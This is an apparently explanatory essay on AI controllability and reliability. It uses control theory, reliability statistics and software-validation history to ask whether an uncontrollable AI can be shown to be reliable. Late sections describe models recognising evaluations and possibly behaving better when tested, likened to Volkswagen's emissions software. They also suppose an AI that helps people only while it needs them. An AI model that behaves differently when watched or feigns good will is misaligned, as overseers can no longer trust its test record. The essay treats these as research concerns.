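# The controllability and reliability of advanced AI, and the research field proposed to study them

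## What control, controllability and reliability mean

Researchers who study the controllability of AI ask whether people can keep an advanced AI system doing what they want, and correct or stop it when it does something else, for as long as it runs. They also ask what evidence could show that people can do this. Opinions on whether such control is possible differ widely. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, include the uncontrollability of AI in a long list of impossibility results, though they mark its proof as not rigorous and as valid under degenerate conditions. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find it far from clear whether anyone can ever control the most capable systems robustly, and they note that many experts think this may require fundamental changes in how those systems are designed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in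 *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, suggest that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the machines. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the word "control" for different things.

### Two definitions of control

Brcic and Yampolskiy say that system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states A desires, which are a subset of all possible states. If A is a thermostat and B is a room, the desired states might be all those in which the room is between 18 and 22 degrees. A doesn't have to be a person, so the definition also allows for an AI controlling a person. It doesn't specify how often the influence must succeed, how long B must stay in a desired state, or where A's desires come from. If a persuasive machine shaped someone's wishes and then fulfilled them, that person would still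 count as in control of the machine. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

Chin and colleagues define control as an entity's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. An entity can be a person, a firm or a country, and a "system" is whatever it uses to reach the goal. The definition excludes goals that physics forbids. It also excludes winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating, and having the sun rise, which happens whatever anyone does. Entities and systems can overlap. The Apollo programme took up to 400,000 workers at its height, so part of the country that had set the goal was also part of the system used to reach it.

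On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or stop making sense. It needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, comparing the result with a goal, deciding and acting. It needs requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to the disturbances it must counter. Finally, the goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

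To keep an office within two degrees of 20°C, a thermostat must read the temperature often enough, and the boiler must be strong enough for a blizzard and have settings that let it run at full power. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do helps keep the temperature in range. Their example of alignment is a delivery company, which relies on its drivers instead of steering each truck. The drivers' aims need to fit the company's only where the two overlap, so it doesn't matter to the company if a driver also wants to learn the guitar in the evenings. Variety and alignment conflict here, because a driver who is free to find a way round a closed road is also free to skip work.

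This definition is broad enough to cover school teachers and governments, but it doesn't mention the AI system. A firm could be in control of its deliveries even if nobody there could correct the AI that plans the routes, as long as the parcels arrived. Chin and colleagues accept this because they are interested in what people can no longer do. Their definition also includes the word "reliably", and they let whoever sets the goal decide the threshold for it. Because this makes reliability part of what control means, the definition already partly answers the question of whether an uncontrollable system can be reliable.

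Control is the ability to influence a system so that it reaches, or stays within, the states one wants. A system is uncontrollable when the people responsible for it can neither keep its behaviour within the range they want nor bring it back there.

### How engineers test controllability

Control engineers have an exact meaning for controllability, at least for linear systems. Such a system follows the rule

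x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and the matrix B describes where the input enters. The system is controllable if, from every starting state, some finite sequence of inputs leads to every target state.

There is a simple test for this, and Chen, in *Controllability and Observability*, derives it by running the rule forward n steps:

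x(n) − Aⁿx(0) = Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0)

The left side is the change that the inputs have to produce. The right side is a combination of the columns of B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. The inputs can produce any change exactly when those columns span all n dimensions, which means that the matrix made of them has rank n. Using more than n steps doesn't make any more changes possible, because Aⁿ is a combination of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem).

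Two water tanks make this concrete. Each step, the first tank loses a tenth of its water and the second loses a fifth. Only the first has a tap. Suppose the tanks stand apart:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t)

Here B is the column (1, 0) and AB is (0.9, 0). Both point the same way, so the rank is 1 where it should be 2, and the system is not controllable. Nothing anyone does with the tap reaches the second tank. Now let a pipe carry the first tank's lost tenth into the second:

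x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₁(t) + 0.8x₂(t)

AB becomes (0.9, 0.1), so the rank is 2 and one tap controls both tanks. If the pipe ran from the second tank to the first, the rank would be 1 again.

The test assumes that inputs can be any size and either sign, so a system that passes it may still be unable to reach some states in practice. Bringing the piped tanks from empty to one unit each in two steps requires inputs of 10 and then −8, so the operator pours in ten units and then bails out eight. If the tap can only pour, the tanks can never go from empty to one unit each, because with these numbers the second tank always holds less than the first.

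Being able to reach a state also doesn't mean being able to stay in it. One step after both tanks hold one unit, the second has dropped to 0.9 whatever the tap does. Keeping the second at one unit would require two units in the first. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 6 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) gives students both questions about a similar pair of tanks: can you reach the state, and can you stay there? Engineers could have defined controllability to include staying in a state. *Linear Systems* (2019), another set of lecture slides, includes the requirement that the input can make any state an equilibrium in its list of alternatives they did not adopt. This is a large omission for a debate about keeping control of something for as long as it runs.

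Controllability also comes in degrees. Chen compares two systems that both pass the test. To make the same move in two steps, one needs inputs of 1 and 1, while the other needs 100 and −99. For AI, the useful notion of controllability is the degree to which a given controller, with given means, can control a system.

Observability is a separate property from controllability. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its initial state. If the first of the piped tanks has a gauge and the second has none, the pair is still controllable, but the gauge gives no information about the second tank. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that state controllability is impossible without observability, which is too strong. Mathematically, a system's controllability corresponds to the observability of its dual, which is usually a different system. In practice, an operator who cannot see the second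 tank's level will struggle to choose the right inputs, so a gauge there is still useful.

These calculations can't be done for a large AI system, because its behaviour is not linear and nobody has the matrices A and B for it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that controllability in the engineer's sense relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. They argue that where the context changes or the scope of action has no limits, nobody can design controls that limit failures, at least until someone builds world models with provable claims.

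### Reliability as a function of time

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job, under stated conditions, for a stated time. If T is the time of the first failure, the reliability function R(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that the system has not failed by time t, so it never rises as t increases.

The simplest case has a constant failure rate λ. If the system has worked until now, the chance that it fails in the next short interval dt is λ·dt, whatever its age. The probability R(t) that it is still working at time t then follows dR/dt = −λR, and since the system starts in working order, R(t) = exp(−λt). With an average of one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of running for 100 hours without failure is about 90%. For 1,000 hours it is 37%, and for 10,000 hours about one in 22,000. For any constant λ above zero, R(t) approaches zero as t increases, so calling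 a system reliable means little without specifying a period.

A constant failure rate λ suits parts that fail at random and do not wear out. It is much less suitable for a system that learns or that its makers keep updating, because each change may raise or lower λ.

Uptime is different from reliability. As an example of a quantitative goal, Chin and colleagues use equipment that should be within its operating conditions 95% of the time. A machine that runs for an average of 19 hours between one-hour outages meets that goal, and so does one that runs for an average of 19 years between one-year outages. If failure rates are constant, the first machine has about a 1 in 200 chance of completing a 100-hour job without a failure, while the second almost always completes it.

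R(t) depends on how the required job is defined. A chatbot required only to answer within two seconds can have an excellent R(t) even if it consistently gives bad advice.

### Four properties that come apart

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want of it. Any one of safety, alignment, reliability and controllability can exist without the other three, though it is easy to talk as if they always occur together. Dogs provide an example of each case.

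A dog can be reliable, safe, aligned or controllable without having any of the other three properties. A guard dog that attacks everyone who enters the yard is reliable, but it also bites the doctor the family sent for, cares nothing for the family's wishes, and won't let go for anyone. An old lapdog may be safe, but it sleeps through burglaries, cares only about its cushion and ignores every command. A devoted puppy that wants to get the child home, just as its owner does, is aligned, but it may tangle the lead, pull the child into the road and ignore calls once it is excited. A gun dog that stops at every whistle is controllable, but it seldom finds a bird, would much rather chase sheep, and has usually hurt one before its handler can blow the whistle.

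Definitions in the literature do not always divide the concepts this way. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a system as safe if it avoids leaving its own desired states, so whether something counts as safe depends on whose desires are considered. They define systems as aligned if each gains at least as much from working together as it would from any of them acting in self-interest. Two firms in a price cartel could meet that definition even though their customers would pay higher prices.

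A system can be unsafe even when every part of it is reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this point from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that accidents can arise from inadequate control of how components interact. For example, two trading programs could each follow their specifications and together drive a price to zero. The paper therefore treats control as a property of the whole system of people, institutions and machines.

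### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" where a reader expects control. Manheim and Homewood separate the two by when a measure acts and at what level. Control is operational, and it acts before or during use. Oversight acts after the fact, or at the level of management, policy and law. A shortened version of their list of methods looks like this:

| Method | Kind | When it acts | How it can fail |
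|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, rule-based limits, formal verification | Control | Before use | Gaps in the specification; attackers get round it |
| A human in the loop; shutdown procedures | Control | Before and during use | Tired or inattentive operators; failures that show too late |
| Red-teaming and audits before release | Oversight | Before use | Faults that nobody thought to look for |
| Tiered escalation to a human monitor | Oversight | During use | Slow response |
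| Logs, post-mortems, public disclosures | Oversight | After the event | Late detection; harm that nobody can undo |

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, counts as oversight even though it happens before release, because it only finds the faults. Someone still has to fix or contain them, and Manheim and Homewood hold that all preventive oversight depends on control in this way. Likewise, an alarm from anomaly detection prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can intervene.

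Control requires either limits defined beforehand or a person who can judge what is allowed as it happens. A fuel injector pump works far too fast for a person to supervise, but this is not a problem because engineers understand the system well enough to set its limits in advance. Language models that change code in a complex program are harder to control. Tests or formal proofs can check the result, but a person watching the changes as they happen can't really oversee them, because even the program's own developers often don't understand what a change will do. Putting a person in the loop is not enough if their job is to approve whatever the computer has already decided, because the process is then still effectively automated.

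The distinction between control and oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the system's control if the line and the inspector are counted as one system, but oversees the line if they are counted as two. Manheim and Homewood concede that this is a choice for management to make and write down.

Work on human-centred AI usually doesn't distinguish between the two. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines human controllability as the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system's actions, and extends it to regulators and audit trails. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes a narrower variant, in which users can step in when they need to without monitoring the system in detail or constantly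 correcting it. Both are reasonable design aims but loose measures of control, because they group together an override button, a safety inspector and a court case, which act at very different speeds.

### Full control and sufficient control

Full control is control over everything a system does. Sufficient control is enough control to prevent the outcomes that matter. Chin and colleagues give four reasons why nobody has full control of anything complicated: no goal is certain to be achieved, no control loop works perfectly, no controller has a response to every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through others gives them some power. Control can still be sufficient, as when a shepherd with a dog moves a flock without controlling each sheep. An entity can also control one goal but not another that serves it. A delivery company, for example, can get its parcels delivered on time without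 controlling how its drivers take corners. Giving up some control may even be necessary. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that keeping control of larger goals can mean giving up control of the smaller ones that serve them.

The good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, holds that the simplest of the best possible regulators must behave as a model of what it regulates. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal control, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

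Engineering has a formal parallel. Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, calls a system stabilizable when the part that the inputs cannot reach settles down by itself. The two separate tanks are such a system. The second tank has no tap, but it drains by itself, so it doesn't need one if an empty tank is acceptable. If that tank instead held algae that grew by a fifth at every step, the rank would still be 1, but the part out of reach would grow without limit. A proof that people lack full control of a system does not by itself show which case applies. To conclude that sufficient control is also impossible, one must show that the part out of reach behaves like the algae.

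Anyone who claims that control is sufficient must also support that claim, starting by specifying which outcomes matter. Loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer constrain or correct a system, comes in degrees and may be temporary, and many lapses do no lasting damage. But Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as any state from which no return to the desired states is possible, so even one is too many. A claim of sufficient control must therefore specify a period and the probability of avoiding such states throughout it. That probability is a reliability, R(t), where the required function is avoiding catastrophe.

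## Whether a system nobody can control can still be reliable

A system can be reliable even if nobody can control it. A clock sealed in concrete may keep good time for ten years, although nobody could reset it if it drifted. Its reliability R(t) doesn't depend on whether anyone can intervene or knows the value of R(t).

Showing that a system is reliable is harder, because it takes evidence. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives control engineers an exact version of the difference between having a property and being shown to have it. It starts with a class of possible systems that includes the real one, and with data collected from the real one. Usually many systems in the class could have produced the same data, and the data establish a property only if all of those systems have it. If some of them lack it, the data can't show that the real system has it, even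 if it does. This standard is stricter than the one for reliability, which allows for some probability of failure, but showing that a system is reliable also requires ruling out the unreliable systems that would have looked the same so far.

### An argument from correction

A more plausible claim than "uncontrollable, therefore unreliable" is that nobody could show an uncontrollable AI to be reliable. The argument for it set out here is a reconstruction, since its parts come from different places:

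1. Showing that a system is reliable means justifying an upper limit on its failures, under stated conditions and for a stated time.
2. A system that keeps learning leaves the conditions that the evidence covered.
3. From then on, the limit stays justified only if someone can correct the system when it departs from what it should do.
4. Nobody can correct an uncontrollable system.

It follows that nobody can show an uncontrollable system to be reliable if it keeps learning. Some of the premises for this argument appear in the literature. *Limits to Control*, the topic page of a proposed research field, defines fully autonomous AI as machinery that persistently learns new functions from its environment, and states that engineering control of such machinery requires tracking its effects and then correcting them. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that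 nobody can fully control advanced AI.

Without the word "justified", the argument would imply that every uncontrollable learning system fails too often. That is false, because such a system might happen never to fail.

### Evidence about a system that keeps changing

A claim that a system is reliable has to set a limit on failures under stated conditions over a stated period. This requirement is hard to dispute, because it is little more than the definition of reliability, but it leaves open how to justify the claim. One way is to watch the system run, though the number of trials restricts how low a failure rate anyone can claim. Another is to understand how the system works. For example, engineers can prove some simple programs correct for every input, including those nobody has tried.

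As a learning system changes, evidence about how earlier versions behaved can stop applying, but evidence about limits that all versions share still applies. Suppose a spam filter retrains itself every night. Its accuracy last month is a poor guide to its accuracy in five years, when both the filter and the spam will have changed. But if the filter can only deliver a message or move it to a spam folder, and retraining can't give it the ability to delete anything, its owner can be confident that it will never delete a message. The more things a system can do, the harder it is to find shared limits that rule out serious harm.

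Could people test each new version instead? That isn't enough even if every version passes. Take a system with two quantities, p and q, that should both stay near zero. The first version follows

p(t+1) = 2q(t), q(t+1) = 0

and the second follows

p(t+1) = 0, q(t+1) = 2p(t)

Either version, running alone, brings both quantities to zero within two steps from any starting point. But if the system alternates between them, beginning with the second version at p = 1 and q = 0, q is 2 after one step, p is 4 after two, and q is 8 after three, and the larger quantity keeps doubling. Anyone who vouches for a learning system therefore has to know something about how it changes, as well as how each version behaves.

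### Parts that settle by themselves

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only someone's correction can keep the limit justified. A system may also correct itself. The two separate tanks were stabilizable because the one without a tap drained anyway. Peet, in *Modern Control Systems*, writes x₂ for the part of a system's state that no input reaches. For a system that moves in steps, this part follows its own rule:

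x₂(t+1) = A₂₂x₂(t)

If zero represents the state people want, x₂ must approach zero under this rule but need not reach it in finite time.

The simplest case is a single number x that measures how far a system has departed from what it should do, with no input at all. Compare

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and x(t+1) = 1.1x(t)

Nobody can control either system. When the factor is 0.5, a departure of 1 shrinks to less than 0.001 after ten steps. When the factor is 1.1, a departure of 0.001 grows to more than 1 after 73 steps and more than 1,000 after 145.

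Real systems face constant disturbances, so suppose each step also adds one of at most 0.1 in either direction. With the factor 0.5, a system that starts at zero never gets further than 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 from zero. If its job is to stay within 1 of zero, it will do so without intervention for as long as the rule and the limit on disturbances hold. With the factor 1.1, one small disturbance can be enough to push the system out of that range eventually.

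Friedland's textbook *Control System Design* gives physical examples of systems with parts that no input can affect. In one, a voltage source feeds an electrical bridge, a network of two parallel branches with a resistor between them. When the branches balance exactly, the source has no effect on the voltage across that resistor, but this voltage decays to zero anyway. In another, two carts are connected by a spring and a motor that pushes them apart or pulls them together. The motor can change the distance between the carts but not the motion of their common centre of mass, so if the pair is drifting, it keeps drifting. An engineer can usually ignore the voltage, but the drift is a serious problem if the carts need to stay in place.

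So the argument needs the weaker premise that the limit stays justified only if someone can correct departures or there is good reason to think they die out by themselves. People could then, in principle, show that an uncontrollable system is reliable, but they would have to know whether its departures die out by themselves.

### Telling 0.5 from 1.1

With exact measurements, one step is enough to tell the two systems apart, as long as x isn't zero. If x goes from 1 to 0.5, the factor is 0.5. But if x has only ever been zero, the factor could be anything, because 0.5 times zero and 1.1 times zero are both zero. So if a system has never departed from what it should do, its record gives no information about whether it would come back after a departure.

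van Waarde and colleagues prove this for linear systems of any size. When there are no inputs and the data contain no noise, the data establish that a system settles only if they identify the system uniquely. For a state made of n numbers, this means that the system must have visited n independent states, none of which is a combination of the others.

Someone who can steer a system doesn't always need to know exactly what it is. In one example, three readings of a state described by two numbers leave infinitely many systems possible, yet a single feedback rule makes every one of them settle. Someone who can only watch has to know how the whole system behaves. To this extent the sceptics are right, because giving up control increases what people must know before they can call a system reliable.

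Measurement errors make the problem worse. Suppose a departure is multiplied at each step by 0.99 in one system and 1.01 in another. One step after a departure of 1, the two systems differ by only 0.02, which a slightly inaccurate instrument would miss. After 50 steps the difference is obvious, because the departure has either shrunk to about 0.61 or grown to about 1.64. Waiting that long for better evidence is fine if a departure of 1.64 does no harm.

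Most systems of interest are also nonlinear, so their response to small departures is a poor guide to their response to large ones. Under the rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)³, a departure of 0.7 shrinks to 0.693 and continues to shrink toward zero. A departure of 0.72 grows to 0.733 and continues to grow without limit. Someone who tested this system a thousand times with departures of up to 0.7 would see it recover every time.

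Ordinary tests can also miss some parts of a system. Friedland describes a system with four internal quantities that, when measured, responds to its inputs like a system with only one. The inputs do not affect two of the quantities, and two do not affect the output, with one quantity in both pairs. In his example, the hidden quantities all decay harmlessly. If one of them grew instead, tests that started from rest would give the same results, and the first sign of trouble might come much later.

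Knowing that a system is uncontrollable does not settle whether it can be stabilized. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) contains a data set that only uncontrollable systems fit. Some of those systems are still stabilizable, depending on a number that the data do not determine. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (2025) shows that engineers who already know that a system is stabilizable can sometimes design a controller that makes it settle, even when the data alone are not enough to establish that it is stabilizable. For a bridge circuit, this prior knowledge comes from physics, but it is much less clear where it would come from for an AI that rewrites itself.

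### Uncontrollable by whom, and by what means

By definition, the people responsible for an uncontrollable system cannot correct it with the means they have. Showing that a given AI fits this definition is harder. An argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI, such as Yampolskiy's, doesn't show this, because people may still have sufficient control, perhaps by delegating correction to another machine.

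It also matters whether changing the design would help. Friedland points out that the bridge is uncontrollable only when its parts are in one exact ratio, so replacing a resistor restores some control. The carts are uncontrollable whatever their masses and the spring's stiffness, because only an outside force can move their centre of mass. The two failures look alike in a table of numbers. A claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable could likewise be about particular designs or all possible ones, and only the second claim would rule out solving the problem with a different design.

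### Tides, a silent probe and a benevolent AI

Nobody can control the tides, but harbour masters plan by tide tables and are rarely far wrong. Storms push the water above or below the predicted level, but only until the weather passes. Lack of control therefore doesn't by itself prevent people from showing that a system is reliable. The example doesn't refute the argument from correction, though, because tides don't learn or adapt to shipping timetables.

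A space probe out of radio contact is closer to an AI, because people built it to do a job. Suppose its parts fail at random, on average once in 10,000 hours. It then has about a 99% chance of surviving 100 hours of silence, and engineers can justify that figure from tests on the ground even though they can't intervene during the silence. They had control earlier, when they designed the probe and gave it routines for recovering from faults. That earlier control is enough because the probe remains the one they tested, apart from some wear. If it rewrote its own software during the silence, the tests would cover only the earlier version, and the engineers would need some other reason to think the changes were harmless.

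An AI that wanted what is good for people, was very good at bringing it about, and took no orders from anyone would be both reliable and uncontrollable, so the two are compatible. But people could not identify such an AI from its record alone. An AI that helped people only while it still needed them would have an equally good record, as would one with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, if the error had not yet mattered. To tell the three apart, people would need to understand how the AI works and how it will change, or see how it responds when its interests and theirs diverge. The second option is dangerous if nobody can step in afterwards.

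The argument from correction is therefore strong against an AI that keeps changing itself and that people know mainly by its past behaviour. In that case, the lack of control matters because nothing else can justify the limit on failures.

### Reliance and trust

People might rely on an AI that nobody can control without trusting it, since philosophers usually mean more by trust than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Annette Baier's view that others can betray a person who trusts them but can only disappoint a person who merely relies on them. On this view, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats as an open question whether monitoring someone beyond some threshold rules out trust.

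Even if control crowds out trust, losing control does not necessarily turn reliance into trust. Nobody controls the tides, but people rely on them because they know enough about how tides work. This reliance is not trust, because a late tide would not betray anyone.

Accounts of what trust adds to reliance mostly concern motives. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes several. Russell Hardin holds that trusting someone partly means believing that their interests include one's own. Baier describes trust as reliance on a person's good will, as distinct from their "dependable habits". Karen Jones adds the expectation that the person will respond, when the need arises, to the thought that one is counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trustworthiness as a kind of reliability that requires competence and willingness, and notes that philosophers disagree about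 whether it also requires the right motive.

Motives matter here because habits support predictions only in familiar conditions, whereas good will is supposed to carry over to new ones. A person may reasonably expect a good friend to help in a fire, though neither has ever been in one. Good will in an AI would serve the same purpose as an engineer's prior knowledge that a system is stabilizable. But good will is hard to establish because, as Baier herself observes, dependable conduct can also come from fear or other motives compatible with ill will. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports a more basic objection, that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting artefacts because only persons can be objects of genuine trust. In that case people can only rely on the machine, and they need evidence about how it works. Even if the objection is wrong, they need evidence that the machine's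 good will is real and will last.

### How much control to want

Philosophers have questioned whether people should have as much control over AI as possible. Nyholm (2022), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, objects to the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not. If a robot were a person, or even just represented one, complete control over it could be wrong, while having no control over it could be unsafe. Vacek (2023) replies that people should want limited but considerable control, like the control employers have over how their employees work, which gives them no say over the employees' religion. Vacek's answer fits the argument about reliability better, because that argument supports having the power to correct serious departures but not power over everything an AI does.

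Complete obedience wouldn't make a system reliable. Suppose a machine carries out every order perfectly, but its operator gives a wrong order at random once in every 200 on average. The chance of getting through 1,000 orders without a mistake is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. A machine that refused nine out of ten wrong orders, and no right ones, would have about a 61% chance. But if it also refused one right order in 100, and each such refusal counted as a failure, it would do far worse than the machine that always obeyed.

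## How much reliability testing can establish

When people can't correct an AI and don't understand how it works, they have to judge its reliability by its record. Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim about reliability, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### The limit after a perfect record

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on another. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean record very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually rule out every p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the solution of

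(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a hundred trials, that is about 3%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The actual failure rate may be well below the limit, and the test doesn't show how far below. A system that fails once in ten million trials has a 74% chance of completing three million without a failure, which would give it the same record as a system that never fails.

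Three million trials may be feasible for an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks in many steps, because its makers can run many copies at once. With 10,000 copies, three million one-hour tasks take less than two weeks. But someone has to check every result. If the checker misses half of the failures at random, the limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the trials set no limit on how often that kind occurs.

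### Why testing is not enough for aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

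That requirement is so strict because aircraft fly a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could establish reliability by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough to meet the aircraft requirement, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Progress slows because the bugs that show up often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in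 which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, there is about a 92% chance that a century of testing will show no joint failure. The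 same difficulty arises when several AI models check one another's work, especially if they were trained on much the same data.

Systems that act rarely can be an exception, because the bound depends on the number of trials rather than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the required level in 16 days. The exception probably doesn't extend to an AI that makes only a few important decisions, since a realistic test of an important decision is unlikely to take a tenth of a second.

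### What engineers do instead

Littlewood and Strigini also approach the question from the side of belief. Take someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, that person should put the chance of another t hours without a failure at

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program then has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. The same calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 3/t₀ on the failure rate per hour, so the two approaches agree here. In the simplest case, prior knowledge counts as b extra hours of running without failure, and R(t) becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Someone who has tested for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a further million hours without failure therefore needs b to be 999,000. Nearly all of that confidence has to come from what the person had good reason to believe before the test.

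Past success with a development method gives only limited confidence that the next product will meet its target. If ten products made by the same method have all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one will is 11/12.

Engineers often avoid needing such high reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however highly its makers rated it. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure. Separate safety mechanisms provide the rest of the protection. Engineers also keep designs simple, change them in small steps, and put the most safety-critical functions into small subsystems that are easier to analyse.

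The certification guidance for civil aircraft acknowledged that no available method could confirm the required failure rates for software, and called for good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

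A reactor's software needs only modest reliability because a separate mechanism can shut the reactor down. That mechanism is a form of control. An AI that nobody can stop or correct has no equivalent, so the AI itself would have to be as reliable as the whole system needs to be.

### Assumptions that AI agents break

The 3/n limit assumes independent trials. The research organisation METR tests how well AI agents complete software tasks and usually runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data,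 the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less evidence than trying a new one. Six hundred runs without a failure would put the limit at 0.5% if all were independent, but at 3% if they came from 100 tasks and the outcome depended only on the task.

Test conditions also have to resemble those of use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Tests of AI agents tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when the scoring covered the work as a whole. Some conditions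 are hard to test. Nobody can safely test, under real conditions, how an AI will behave when it first has enough power to do serious damage, because the test itself would give it that power.

The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers need a separate estimate for each point in it. A repair may also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. If a company updates its agent every month and runs 100,000 clean trials on each version, it will have run 12 million trials after ten years. But the limit for the current version will still be three in 100,000, unless the company has reason to think its updates did no harm. An agent that remembers earlier tasks can also change between updates.

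Finally, the limit assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption with fairly simple software, which turned on the full emissions controls when it detected laboratory conditions. AI researchers study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Leading models have done well above chance when asked to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and developers running safety tests have found remarks about being tested in their models' written reasoning. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but a clean test record can't rule out that it does.

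Testing can establish much less about an agent that recognises tests. Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and mistakes 1% of tests for real use. Of three million clean tests, only 30,000 are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 10,000 rather than the one in a million testers would have claimed. If the agent recognises every test, the tests set no limit on its failure rate in use, and running more of the same kind doesn't help.

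### From success half the time to success almost always

METR's best-known measure of AI progress uses a much lower standard than any of these. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. An agent may work much faster than the expert, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work unsupervised for 16 hours.

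Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. He assumed a constant hazard, the same constant failure rate that gives R(t) = exp(−λt), with t measured in human minutes. An agent then has a half-life like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon T at success rate p follows from the 50% horizon T₅₀:

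T = T₅₀ · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

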